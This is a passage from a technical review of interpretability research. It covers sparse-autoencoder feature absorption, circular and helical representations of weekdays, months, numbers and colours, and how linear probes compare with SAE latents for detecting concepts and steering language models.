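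The dip may be due more to the limit on active latents than to SAE size. The SAE with 2,048 latents could use only 32 at a time, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. Chanin and colleagues likewise found that sparser SAEs absorb more. Researchers could therefore try raising the limit, which takes less compute than training a very large SAE.

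All of these experiments used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues leave tests on the residual stream of a language model for later work. The results may not carry over to language models. An embedding model's single vector for a text may encode food because food is the text's topic, whereas a token's hidden state in a language model must also help predict the next word.

### Looking for food and body-part latents

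The same study has the most direct evidence of a food latent. Peng and colleagues searched their largest SAE on Google's gemini-embedding-2 for pairs where one latent is a narrower version of the other, and found 114,762 of them. Some of these pairs form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns, so this SAE has a broad food latent and much narrower ones.

It is harder to tell how much of the category the food latent covers. The search finds latents that fire together, so it would miss any food whose latent had absorbed the food direction. The food latent could therefore fail to fire on many foods even if the search finds a long list of narrower latents under it.

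The method of Chanin and colleagues could measure these gaps for food or body parts. For body parts, a researcher would train a probe on labelled words, choose the latents that best detect the category, and list the new words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. For each such word, the researcher would then remove the other active latents one at a time to find which removal lowers the probe's score most. If it is the removal of a latent for "elbow", that latent has probably absorbed "body part". The researcher would also need to repeat the test on the model's answers to a question such as whether an elbow is part of the body, because the probe may rely on information that the model doesn't use.

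As with probes, each occurrence of an ambiguous word needs its own label. A body-part latent should not activate on "head" in "the head of the department", and counting this as a missed activation would overstate absorption.

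## Are numbers and colours represented by single directions?

One direction may be enough to tell whether a word is a number or a colour, but telling which number or colour it is can take several dimensions. Weekdays are a convenient example because there are only seven. Suppose that the hidden state of a weekday is:

$$h = (1,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the day's position on a circle, starting at 0° for Monday and rising by 51.4° a day. For all other words, the three coordinates are zero.

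The direction (1, 0, 0) separates weekdays from other words perfectly and gives all seven days the same score. The difference of means is this direction, because the cosines of seven evenly spaced angles add up to zero, and so do the sines. A probe's success at identifying weekdays therefore doesn't show how the days are arranged.

No single direction can put the days in order around the week. Along the second coordinate, Monday scores 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. A cut-off at 0.8 would still pick out Monday, and each of the other days has a direction that works equally well. All seven directions lie in one plane, so seven successful probes don't mean the days take up seven dimensions.

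### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a feature needs more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some of the model's inputs, such as a point on the circle to each weekday. A feature is reducible if it meets either of two conditions, and irreducible otherwise. The first is that, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two statistically independent groups, as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, for example if a model gives each breed of dog its own direction.

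A circle is not separable in this sense, because knowing the cosine of an angle leaves only two possible values for its sine, however the circle is rotated. It is also unlikely to be a mixture, since a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. But with only seven days, a line through two of them contains 29% of the points, so a yes-or-no test would be too strict. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how separable and how mixture-like a feature is. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other in any rotation. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band.

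To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents by linking those whose decoder columns had a high cosine similarity. Sparsity should give each part of a circle its own latent, and latents for neighbouring parts should have similar columns. They then rebuilt the hidden states using only the latents in one group and plotted the results along their main directions of variation. In GPT-2 small, one group contained the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the two indices combined. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

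A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model does not use, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects answers to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They trained a probe to read a day's position on the circle, moved the hidden state to another day's position, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that the model needs for this task.

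They also compared the probe's circle with the SAE's, both fitted on layer 8 of Mistral. When used on that layer, the probe's circle put the new answer's score 2.58 above the original's on average, compared with 2.01 for the SAE's. On layer 6, the two answers scored about the same with the probe's circle, but the new one was still 2.32 ahead with the SAE's. In this case, the SAE's plane carried over to other layers better than the probe's, although the probe, which was trained with labels, had the stronger effect on the layer where both were fitted.

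Even the circles for days and months may occupy more than two dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the circles also bend through the third.

### Numbers as a line and several circles

Numbers have no natural cycle, but our way of writing them does, since the last digit repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the hidden state of a number *a* as a line plus circles of several periods *T*:

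$$h(a) \approx a\,u + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \left[\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) p_T + \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) q_T\right]$$

The vectors *u*, *p* and *q* are fitted to the model's hidden states. With one circle, the formula describes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so the version with four circles is called a generalised helix. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so that "circle" is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

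The periods complement each other. On the circle of period 100, 27 and 28 are 3.6° apart and easy to confuse. On the circle of period 10, they are 36° apart, but 27 lies at the same point as 7 and 97. Position along the line roughly indicates a number's size, and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the direction of greatest variation among the numbers 0 to 99 is close to such a line. A linear probe could therefore distinguish large numbers from small ones along one direction but miss the last digit completely.

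Kantamneni and Tegmark chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each period, had peaks there. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same peaks in every language model it examined, in older word vectors, and in a count of how often each number occurs in text. A peak therefore doesn't prove that a model has a usable representation of the last digit.

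For example, suppose each number's position on a line is its last digit plus *B* times its number of tens. If *B* is 0.01, the number 27 lies at 7.02 and 34 lies at 4.03, so the last digits form separate clusters. If *B* is 3, both numbers lie at 13, and no probe can tell them apart. The period-10 signal is equally strong in both cases, because changing *B* shifts the average position for every last digit by the same amount.

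Fu and colleagues found that number embeddings can have a periodic signal even when linear probes can't classify the numbers. They compared models with about 300 million parameters, trained on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes on a transformer's embeddings scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although its period-10 signal was stronger. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared, the transformer's periodic signal remained but its probe scores fell to chance. In published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

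To test whether a model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum such as 31 + 15 and replaced the hidden state of the first number with the helix formula's value for another, such as 27. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The table compares the helix with the new number's real hidden state, that state's nine largest principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and a polynomial with nine terms.

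| Task | Real hidden state | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state, and the circles without the line had nearly as much (6.83). A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. On division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components did better than the helix, so the hidden states probably contain information about numbers that the formula leaves out.

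### Adding by rotation

Circles make it possible to add by turning, as on a clock. To add 27 and 15, turn the angle for 27 further by the angle for 15 on each circle:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Last two digits 42 |

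Adding the two hidden states isn't enough to do this, because the new cosine is cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*, which requires multiplication. On the circle of period 10, the new cosine is (−0.31) × (−1) − (−0.95) × 0 = 0.31, the cosine of 72°.

In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward blocks use trigonometric identities like the one above, but they could not isolate that calculation. The evidence is therefore stronger for the helices before and after the addition than for the rotation. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they studied.

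Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, and then converting 14 to February. It does not use the method that the circles of days and months suggest, which is to turn 180° around the circle of twelve months.

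They showed this by taking the part of the hidden state that holds the answer in one prompt and putting it into another. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across months, such transfers worked about as often as the model answers correctly by itself. Moving it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. In these reverse transfers, the model gave one of the two predicted numbers in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the transferred part distinguished them, which a position on a circle of twelve couldn't do.

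The timing is also evidence against rotation, because the answer was present at the last token after layer 18, but the month circle did not appear there until layers 22 to 25. Editing with probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, trained only on addition, could also change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the edit had to be ten times its natural size.

This is consistent with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the hidden state of the day or month in the question. The model can use a circle to identify the month in the question even if it then converts that month to a number. So the shape of a representation alone doesn't show how the model calculates with it.

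### Colour words and human colour space

Colours allow a more direct comparison, because psychologists have measured which ones look similar to people. CIELAB, a standard colour space, has one coordinate for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early transformers trained only on text.

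One study ranked all pairs of 18 common colour words by their similarity in each model and in the CIELAB colour space. When the words appeared in simple sentences, the rank correlation with CIELAB was 0.24 for BERT's best layer and 0.23 for ELECTRA's. These correlations are small but statistically significant. The correlation for fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, was also 0.23, so much of this structure probably comes from which words occur together.

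A second test gave more impressive results. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the CIELAB colour space, using 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. In the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the map explained 76 and 78 percentage points more of the variance than a control with shuffled colours. But the vector for each sample was an average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. With only 18 words and hundreds of dimensions, a linear map could send each word to its typical colour even if the word vectors were random. A new sample that some people called "blue" and others "turquoise" would then land between the two. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between samples and their names. A better test would leave whole colour words out of the fitting.

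Another approach is to look at the model's answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. This suggests that the model encodes some information about how colours relate, but it doesn't show how the hidden states arrange them.

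More recent plots show clearer shapes. Modell and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-embedding model sentences with colour names and reduced the vectors to three dimensions. The colours formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel. They had removed pale colours, very bright ones and names that also refer to fruits or gemstones, which made hue the main difference between the remaining names. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found colours on a bowl-shaped surface in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Hue varies around the bowl, and lightness is a further dimension. In models that also process images, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a closed loop for 100 evenly spaced hues. Hues that people call green are bunched together on the loop, so it reflects language as well as the colour wheel.

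A visible loop of colours can still be a small part of the hidden state. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared all pairwise similarities between colour representations with those in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate human perception, and scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect. For samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the best layers of five text-only models scored 0.20 to 0.26, and the last layers 0.08 to 0.17. Three of the five models scored highest at the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the words.

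Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB three to four times as well as those without one, such as "dull teal". Shared words may explain part of this. Loyola and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each description, so "light green" and "dark green" have similar vectors because both contain "green".

In the same study, a linear probe told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy in layer 6 of Mistral 7B, even though the match with CIELAB was weak. The probe could have done this by learning that words such as "red" count as warm and words such as "blue" as cool, so its accuracy doesn't show how the model lays out colours. Loyola and colleagues argue that a better match predicts better probes, and for one model and task the correlation across layers was 0.70. But only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were significant, compared with about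 5% expected by chance.

### Fixing red to a chosen direction

Researchers have also tried to predict where a model puts a colour. They trained a small transformer on equations such as "red + blue = purple", using 216 colours from a grid of red, green and blue values. The model received the colours only as arbitrary tokens, but its embeddings reflected the grid. A linear probe fitted to all the colours except one could roughly locate the missing one. The 2021 study lacked this kind of test.

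The researchers then trained new models with an extra loss term that pulled the hidden states for equations labelled "red" towards the first coordinate axis. Only about 0.12% of the training equations had this label, and even pure red received it only 8% of the time. The term also moved other colours towards the axis, so a second term pushed all hidden states away from it. With both terms, red lay near the axis, reddish colours lay partly along it and most others were nearly perpendicular to it. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary model's.

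Probes could still recover the colour grid about as well as before, although this comparison was noisy. Red can therefore have its own direction within a three-dimensional colour space. The researchers had not yet removed the chosen direction to test whether the model could still mix red, so it is unclear how much the model relies on it.

### How an SAE represents a curve

Each latent adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so an SAE has to represent a curve using fixed directions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of work by Bhalla and colleagues, many of whom work there, describes three ways to do this. In "shattering", every point on the curve has its own latent. In "compact capture", a few latents act as shared coordinates for the whole curve. In "dilution", a mixture of the two, many latents cover overlapping regions of the curve.

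Shattering the weekday circle from the start of this section takes seven latents, whose decoder columns are the seven hidden states, and only one fires at a time. Compact capture takes three latents, with columns (1, 2, 0), (1, −1, 1.73) and (1, −1, −1.73). Monday, (1, 1, 0), is two-thirds of the first column plus one-sixth of each of the others. When each activation is weighted by the length of its column, the L1 penalty is 1.41 for shattering and 2.24 for compact capture. An SAE with enough latents should therefore tend to learn the shattered solution, much as it tends to split a broad category into narrower ones. Shattering a continuous range such as hue would take a great many latents to cover every point exactly.

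Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes most compactly when about four latents could fire at once. With fewer, they split each shape into pieces represented by different latents, and with many more, they spread each shape thinly across many latents.

Goodfire trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct the shapes that represent days, colours, temperatures and other concepts. Accuracy kept improving as the number of latents rose well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupies, so the SAEs had not found a compact set of coordinates. Goodfire calls this dilution. For temperature, one latent described as "Cold weather and its effects" fired at one end of the curve, and another for extreme heat fired at the other.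 For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others covered a decade.

Searching for curves by comparing the cosines between columns can therefore miss some of them. In the weekday example, the shattered columns for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.81, so the method of Engels and colleagues would link all seven in a chain. Any two of the three compact columns have a cosine of −0.2, so the same method would miss them. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire, using a statistical model that separates how often each latent fires from how it affects the others. Latents that share a curve may consistently fire together or consistently fire apart, and both patterns count as a link.

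In a test on a very small sample of nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups and decoder similarity did not. When applied to a whole SAE, the method found the colours and temperatures again, and also a curve for how uncertain scientific measurements are. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

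### Learning whole subspaces

Another option is to make a subspace the autoencoder's basic unit. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun do this by dividing the latents into blocks. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a short vector of coordinates for each block, keeps the blocks whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates can be negative because the method drops the ReLU. A block with three columns could therefore represent every weekday in the example exactly, and the sparsity rule would count it as one active unit.

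On artificial shapes, blocks recovered the originals much better than an SAE did, even when the researchers compared one block with the SAE's best set of the same number of directions. The same principle improved two other methods that look for subspaces, MFA and SMixAE. In the vision model DINOv3, one block followed the parts of an arch from its base to its top. The blocks had room for 16 dimensions but rarely used more than four, and most concepts took up two to four.

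These results don't show how many dimensions concepts have in language models, because Fel and colleagues tested only vision models. A block might also combine several one-dimensional concepts that tend to occur together. Engels and colleagues' tests could help rule this out by checking whether the coordinates within a block are independent or never active together.

Researchers with labelled data can learn a subspace directly. Feucht and colleagues did this to find the part of the hidden state that holds the answer. They searched for perpendicular directions such that swapping only the hidden state's components along them between two prompts would change the model's output as predicted. Eight dimensions worked best for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and addition, but these were the largest sizes they tried.

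### Directions as local descriptions

Single directions still have some use when a model represents a concept as a curve. Goodfire still considers SAEs a useful tool, and a latent for cold weather accurately labels one end of the temperature curve. Modell and colleagues also point out that researchers have often found curves by recombining SAE directions.

Curvature can help linear probes. Suppose temperature runs from *z* = 0 for freezing to *z* = 1 for boiling. If the hidden states lie on a straight line, a linear probe can separate hot from cold but can't pick out mild, because its score can only rise or fall steadily along the line. If they lie on the curve (*z*, *z*²), projecting onto (1, −1) gives *z* − *z*², which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Modell and colleagues suggest that representations curve for this reason, since each extra dimension lets the next layer read more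 properties with a simple projection.

A direction that describes one part of a curve may be wrong elsewhere. On a circle of hues with red at 0° and cyan at 180°, a small step forward is along (0, 1) at red but along (0, −1) at cyan. Adding a vector that moves red slightly towards orange would therefore move cyan backwards, towards green.

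## Which is better for detecting a category and for steering a model?

A linear probe on hidden states usually detects a category at least as well as an SAE does, provided researchers can name the category and collect examples of it. The ranking is different for steering, which means adding a direction to hidden states during a run to change the output. In *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts, single decoder features steered better than the weight vectors of trained probes. The difference of means steered better than both, and telling the model what to write about worked best of all.

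### Latents and probes as detectors

There are two ways to detect a category with an SAE. One is to use a single latent and classify a word as a food whenever the latent's strength is above a cut-off. The other is to train a probe on the strengths of many latents, which gives the score:

$$\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \cdots + \beta_k z_k$$

If the food latent doesn't fire on "apple" because an "apple" latent has absorbed its role, the single-latent detector misses the word. The probe on many latents can still detect it by giving the "apple" latent a positive weight. An ordinary linear probe scores the hidden state directly, without using the SAE, so absorption doesn't affect it.

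### The 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on hidden states across 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks were close to semantic categories, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others were more abstract, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The main tests used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. The probes used only the last token of each text, at the layer where probes on hidden states did best.

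Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The five baselines, all trained on hidden states, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With this many methods and tasks, SAE probes would win some comparisons by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the highest validation AUC for each task and measured its AUC on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

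They expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor, because a probe on latents has less to learn if the latents already represent concepts. The table shows the four conditions they tested.

| Condition | Change to the data | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
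| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or reworded, or with different kinds of names | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Using validation data to choose a method would be unreliable in these cases, because the data has wrong labels or comes from a different source than the test data.

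One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that responds to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on its French translation. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. A food latent could have the same limitation, so it is worth testing on "fromage" as well as "cheese".

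Overall, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but it used one dataset and took each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this highest-strength method on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline hidden-state probe that learns which tokens to weight most, because much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

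An SAE computes its latents from the hidden state, so they can't contain information the hidden state lacks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that this is why SAE probes do worse. But it can't be the full explanation, because a linear probe can use only linearly readable information, and a nonlinear encoder can make more information linearly readable. In the earlier temperature example, a linear probe couldn't pick out mild along a straight line from freezing (*t* = 0) to boiling (*t* = 1). A probe on two latents with strengths ReLU(*t*) and ReLU(*t* − 0.5) can, because the first strength minus twice the second is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. SAE probes could therefore have outperformed the baselines in principle, although three of the five baselines were also nonlinear.

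The smaller SAE probes may also have performed worse because their latents were ranked by average strength, which favours latents that fire very strongly on a few examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim note that correcting for this improves probes on fewer than 32 latents but isn't needed for larger ones. The results for 16 latents therefore probably understate how well such probes can perform. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

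### How well can one latent do?

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same 113 tasks on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. For one of its SAEs, it reports an average AUC of 0.791 for the best single latent and 0.859 for the best five together. A concept split across several latents would produce a gap like this.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) traces part of the weakness of single latents to the encoder. An ordinary encoder's dot product grows with the length of the hidden state. Suppose one token's hidden state has length 100 and a cosine of 0.2 with the food row, and another's has length 10 and a cosine of 0.8. The first scores 20 and the second scores 8, even though the second points much closer to the food direction. Length has little effect on the transformer itself, which rescales the hidden state before each block uses it.

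Their encoder uses this score instead:

$$s\,\|h\|^{a}\cos(h, e_i) + c_i$$

Here *h* is the hidden state minus the decoder's constant, *e_i* is the encoder row, and *s*, *a* and *c_i* are learned. With *a* = 1, this is the ordinary dot product for rows of length 1, and with *a* = 0, the length of *h* has no effect. When all latents shared one value of *a*, its trained value was about 0.26. With that value, the first token in the example would score 0.66*s* and the second 1.46*s*, before the constant is added.

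On Qwen3-8B, the best single latent in an ordinary SAE had an average accuracy of 0.667 over eight classification datasets. With the new encoder, this rose to 0.808, or 0.813 when each latent had its own *a*. The reconstructions were equally accurate. The largest gains were on detecting languages and programming code, but the gain was still 9 points without those two. On sentiment, the ordinary SAE was 3.5 points ahead. The gain was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the later layers of three models that use a different rescaling step.

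Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the gain to concepts that the ordinary SAE never learns. When they matched latents between the two SAEs and used only the matched ones, the gap fell from about 15 points to 2. But two latents matched only if they fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder columns, so a good food latent in the ordinary SAE could fail to match just because hidden states with large norms crowd it out. In another experiment, they kept a trained SAE's weights and changed only the scoring formula, and its accuracy shifted to the level associated with the new formula. The ordinary SAE may therefore contain many of the missing concepts but activate them on the wrong tokens.

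This experiment compares two kinds of SAE, so an accuracy of 0.81 doesn't show that one latent can compete with a probe on hidden states.

### A few positives, or a few hundred latents

A probe needs labelled examples, and a rare category may have few. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

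The earlier formula for the noise in a difference of means suggests why. If both classes vary equally, going from five examples of each to five positives and 1,750 negatives roughly halves the variance of the noise. Going from 100 of each to 100 positives and 1,750 negatives does too, but by then the noise is too small to affect detection much. A researcher with only a few food words should therefore still use plenty of non-food words. The extra negatives did not clearly help when the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails. AUC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points.

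Parts of speech show how many latents a category can involve. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, 2026) trained a probe on the latents of a Llama-3-8B SAE for each of 17 tags, such as noun, verb and punctuation. For each tag, they ranked the latents by probe weight and kept just enough of the top-ranked ones for at least one to fire on 95% of the tag's tokens. Across all tags, they kept 498 of the 131,072 latents.

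| Input to the classifier | Accuracy over all tags |
|---|---|
| 498 selected latents | 0.88 |
| Hidden states at layer 30 | 0.92 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 |

The latents keep most of the information in the hidden states they come from, using an eighth as many numbers, but the hidden states still perform better. The embeddings, which contain no context, perform as well as the latents.

No single latent represented a part of speech. In simple test sentences, at least one latent from the right group fired on 94% of words. But when any latent in a group fired, the word belonged to that part of speech only 19% of the time. The classifier does much better because it weighs the latents against each other. Bondielli and colleagues also found that tags with few word forms, such as determiners, needed fewer latents than nouns or verbs. Food has many members and gains new ones, so it probably needs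 more latents, as nouns do.

### AxBench

AxBench tests detection and steering on the same concepts, using chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had its own latent. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express it, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negative examples. The methods that need labels received 144 training examples per concept. The test data also included texts that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about palm trees for a concept about hands.

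To test steering, they added each method's direction to the hidden states while the model answered everyday instructions. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

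| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | not tested |

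LoRA retrains the model by adding a small number of weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

For detection, which latent was used mattered far more than whether the method was an SAE or a probe. The latent that supplied the concept's name scored 0.695, while the latent that performed best on the training examples scored 0.917. This suggests that many of the automatic descriptions were wrong or too narrow. The small differences among the top methods mean little, because a classifier that counted words reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini's word choice probably revealed the concept.

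The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE latents at steering. This fits the earlier distinction between read and write directions, since a probe's weights are only a read direction. The difference of means scored better than the SAE latent in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so its lead was modest.

All the scores for added directions are low. If one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be about 0.165. Stronger steering made every method's answers follow the instructions less well. Prompting avoids this problem because training has already taught the model to work a requested topic into a fluent answer.

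Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor SAE results on the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas. Better descriptions can't be the only remedy, though, because choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The smaller model's SAEs were trained on the version without chat training, but that mismatch is probably not the main cause either, since SAE steering scores were about as low on the larger model.

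### Choosing latents by their effect

Another possible cause is that the latents that best detect a concept are often poor at making the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its decoder column most directly promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent is amplified.

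Suppose a latent fires on "bread" and "cheese" and its column promotes the same words. Its input score is high. Its output score is also high if amplifying it makes the model write about bread and cheese, but low if amplifying it mostly changes the grammar. No one could have predicted that low score from the texts that activate the latent.

Arad and colleagues found that latents with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This result matches what Nalagatla and colleagues found for single coordinates. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models and steered with one latent at a time.

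Later work also found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared the top-ranked latents with a probe's direction and reported that latents similar to the probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. If a concept has split into several latents, a ranking may pick one and leave out others that would work as well, so the paper suggests adding them.

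### The May 2026 reply to AxBench

*Steering LLMs?*, by Jørgensen and Hansen, is a more direct reply. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, including ones on cooking, biology and sport, and used the users' tags as labels. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

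On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. The table lists the main differences between the two experiments.

| | Wu and colleagues | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|
| Concept names | Automatic descriptions of latents | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Concepts tested | 500 sampled from a public list | The 50 best matches per forum |
| Change to the hidden state | Adds a multiple of the decoder column | Sets the latent to a fixed strength |
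| Prompts used to choose the strength | 5, with 5 more for testing | 15 of 20, with repeated splits |
| Active latents per token | More | About 10 |

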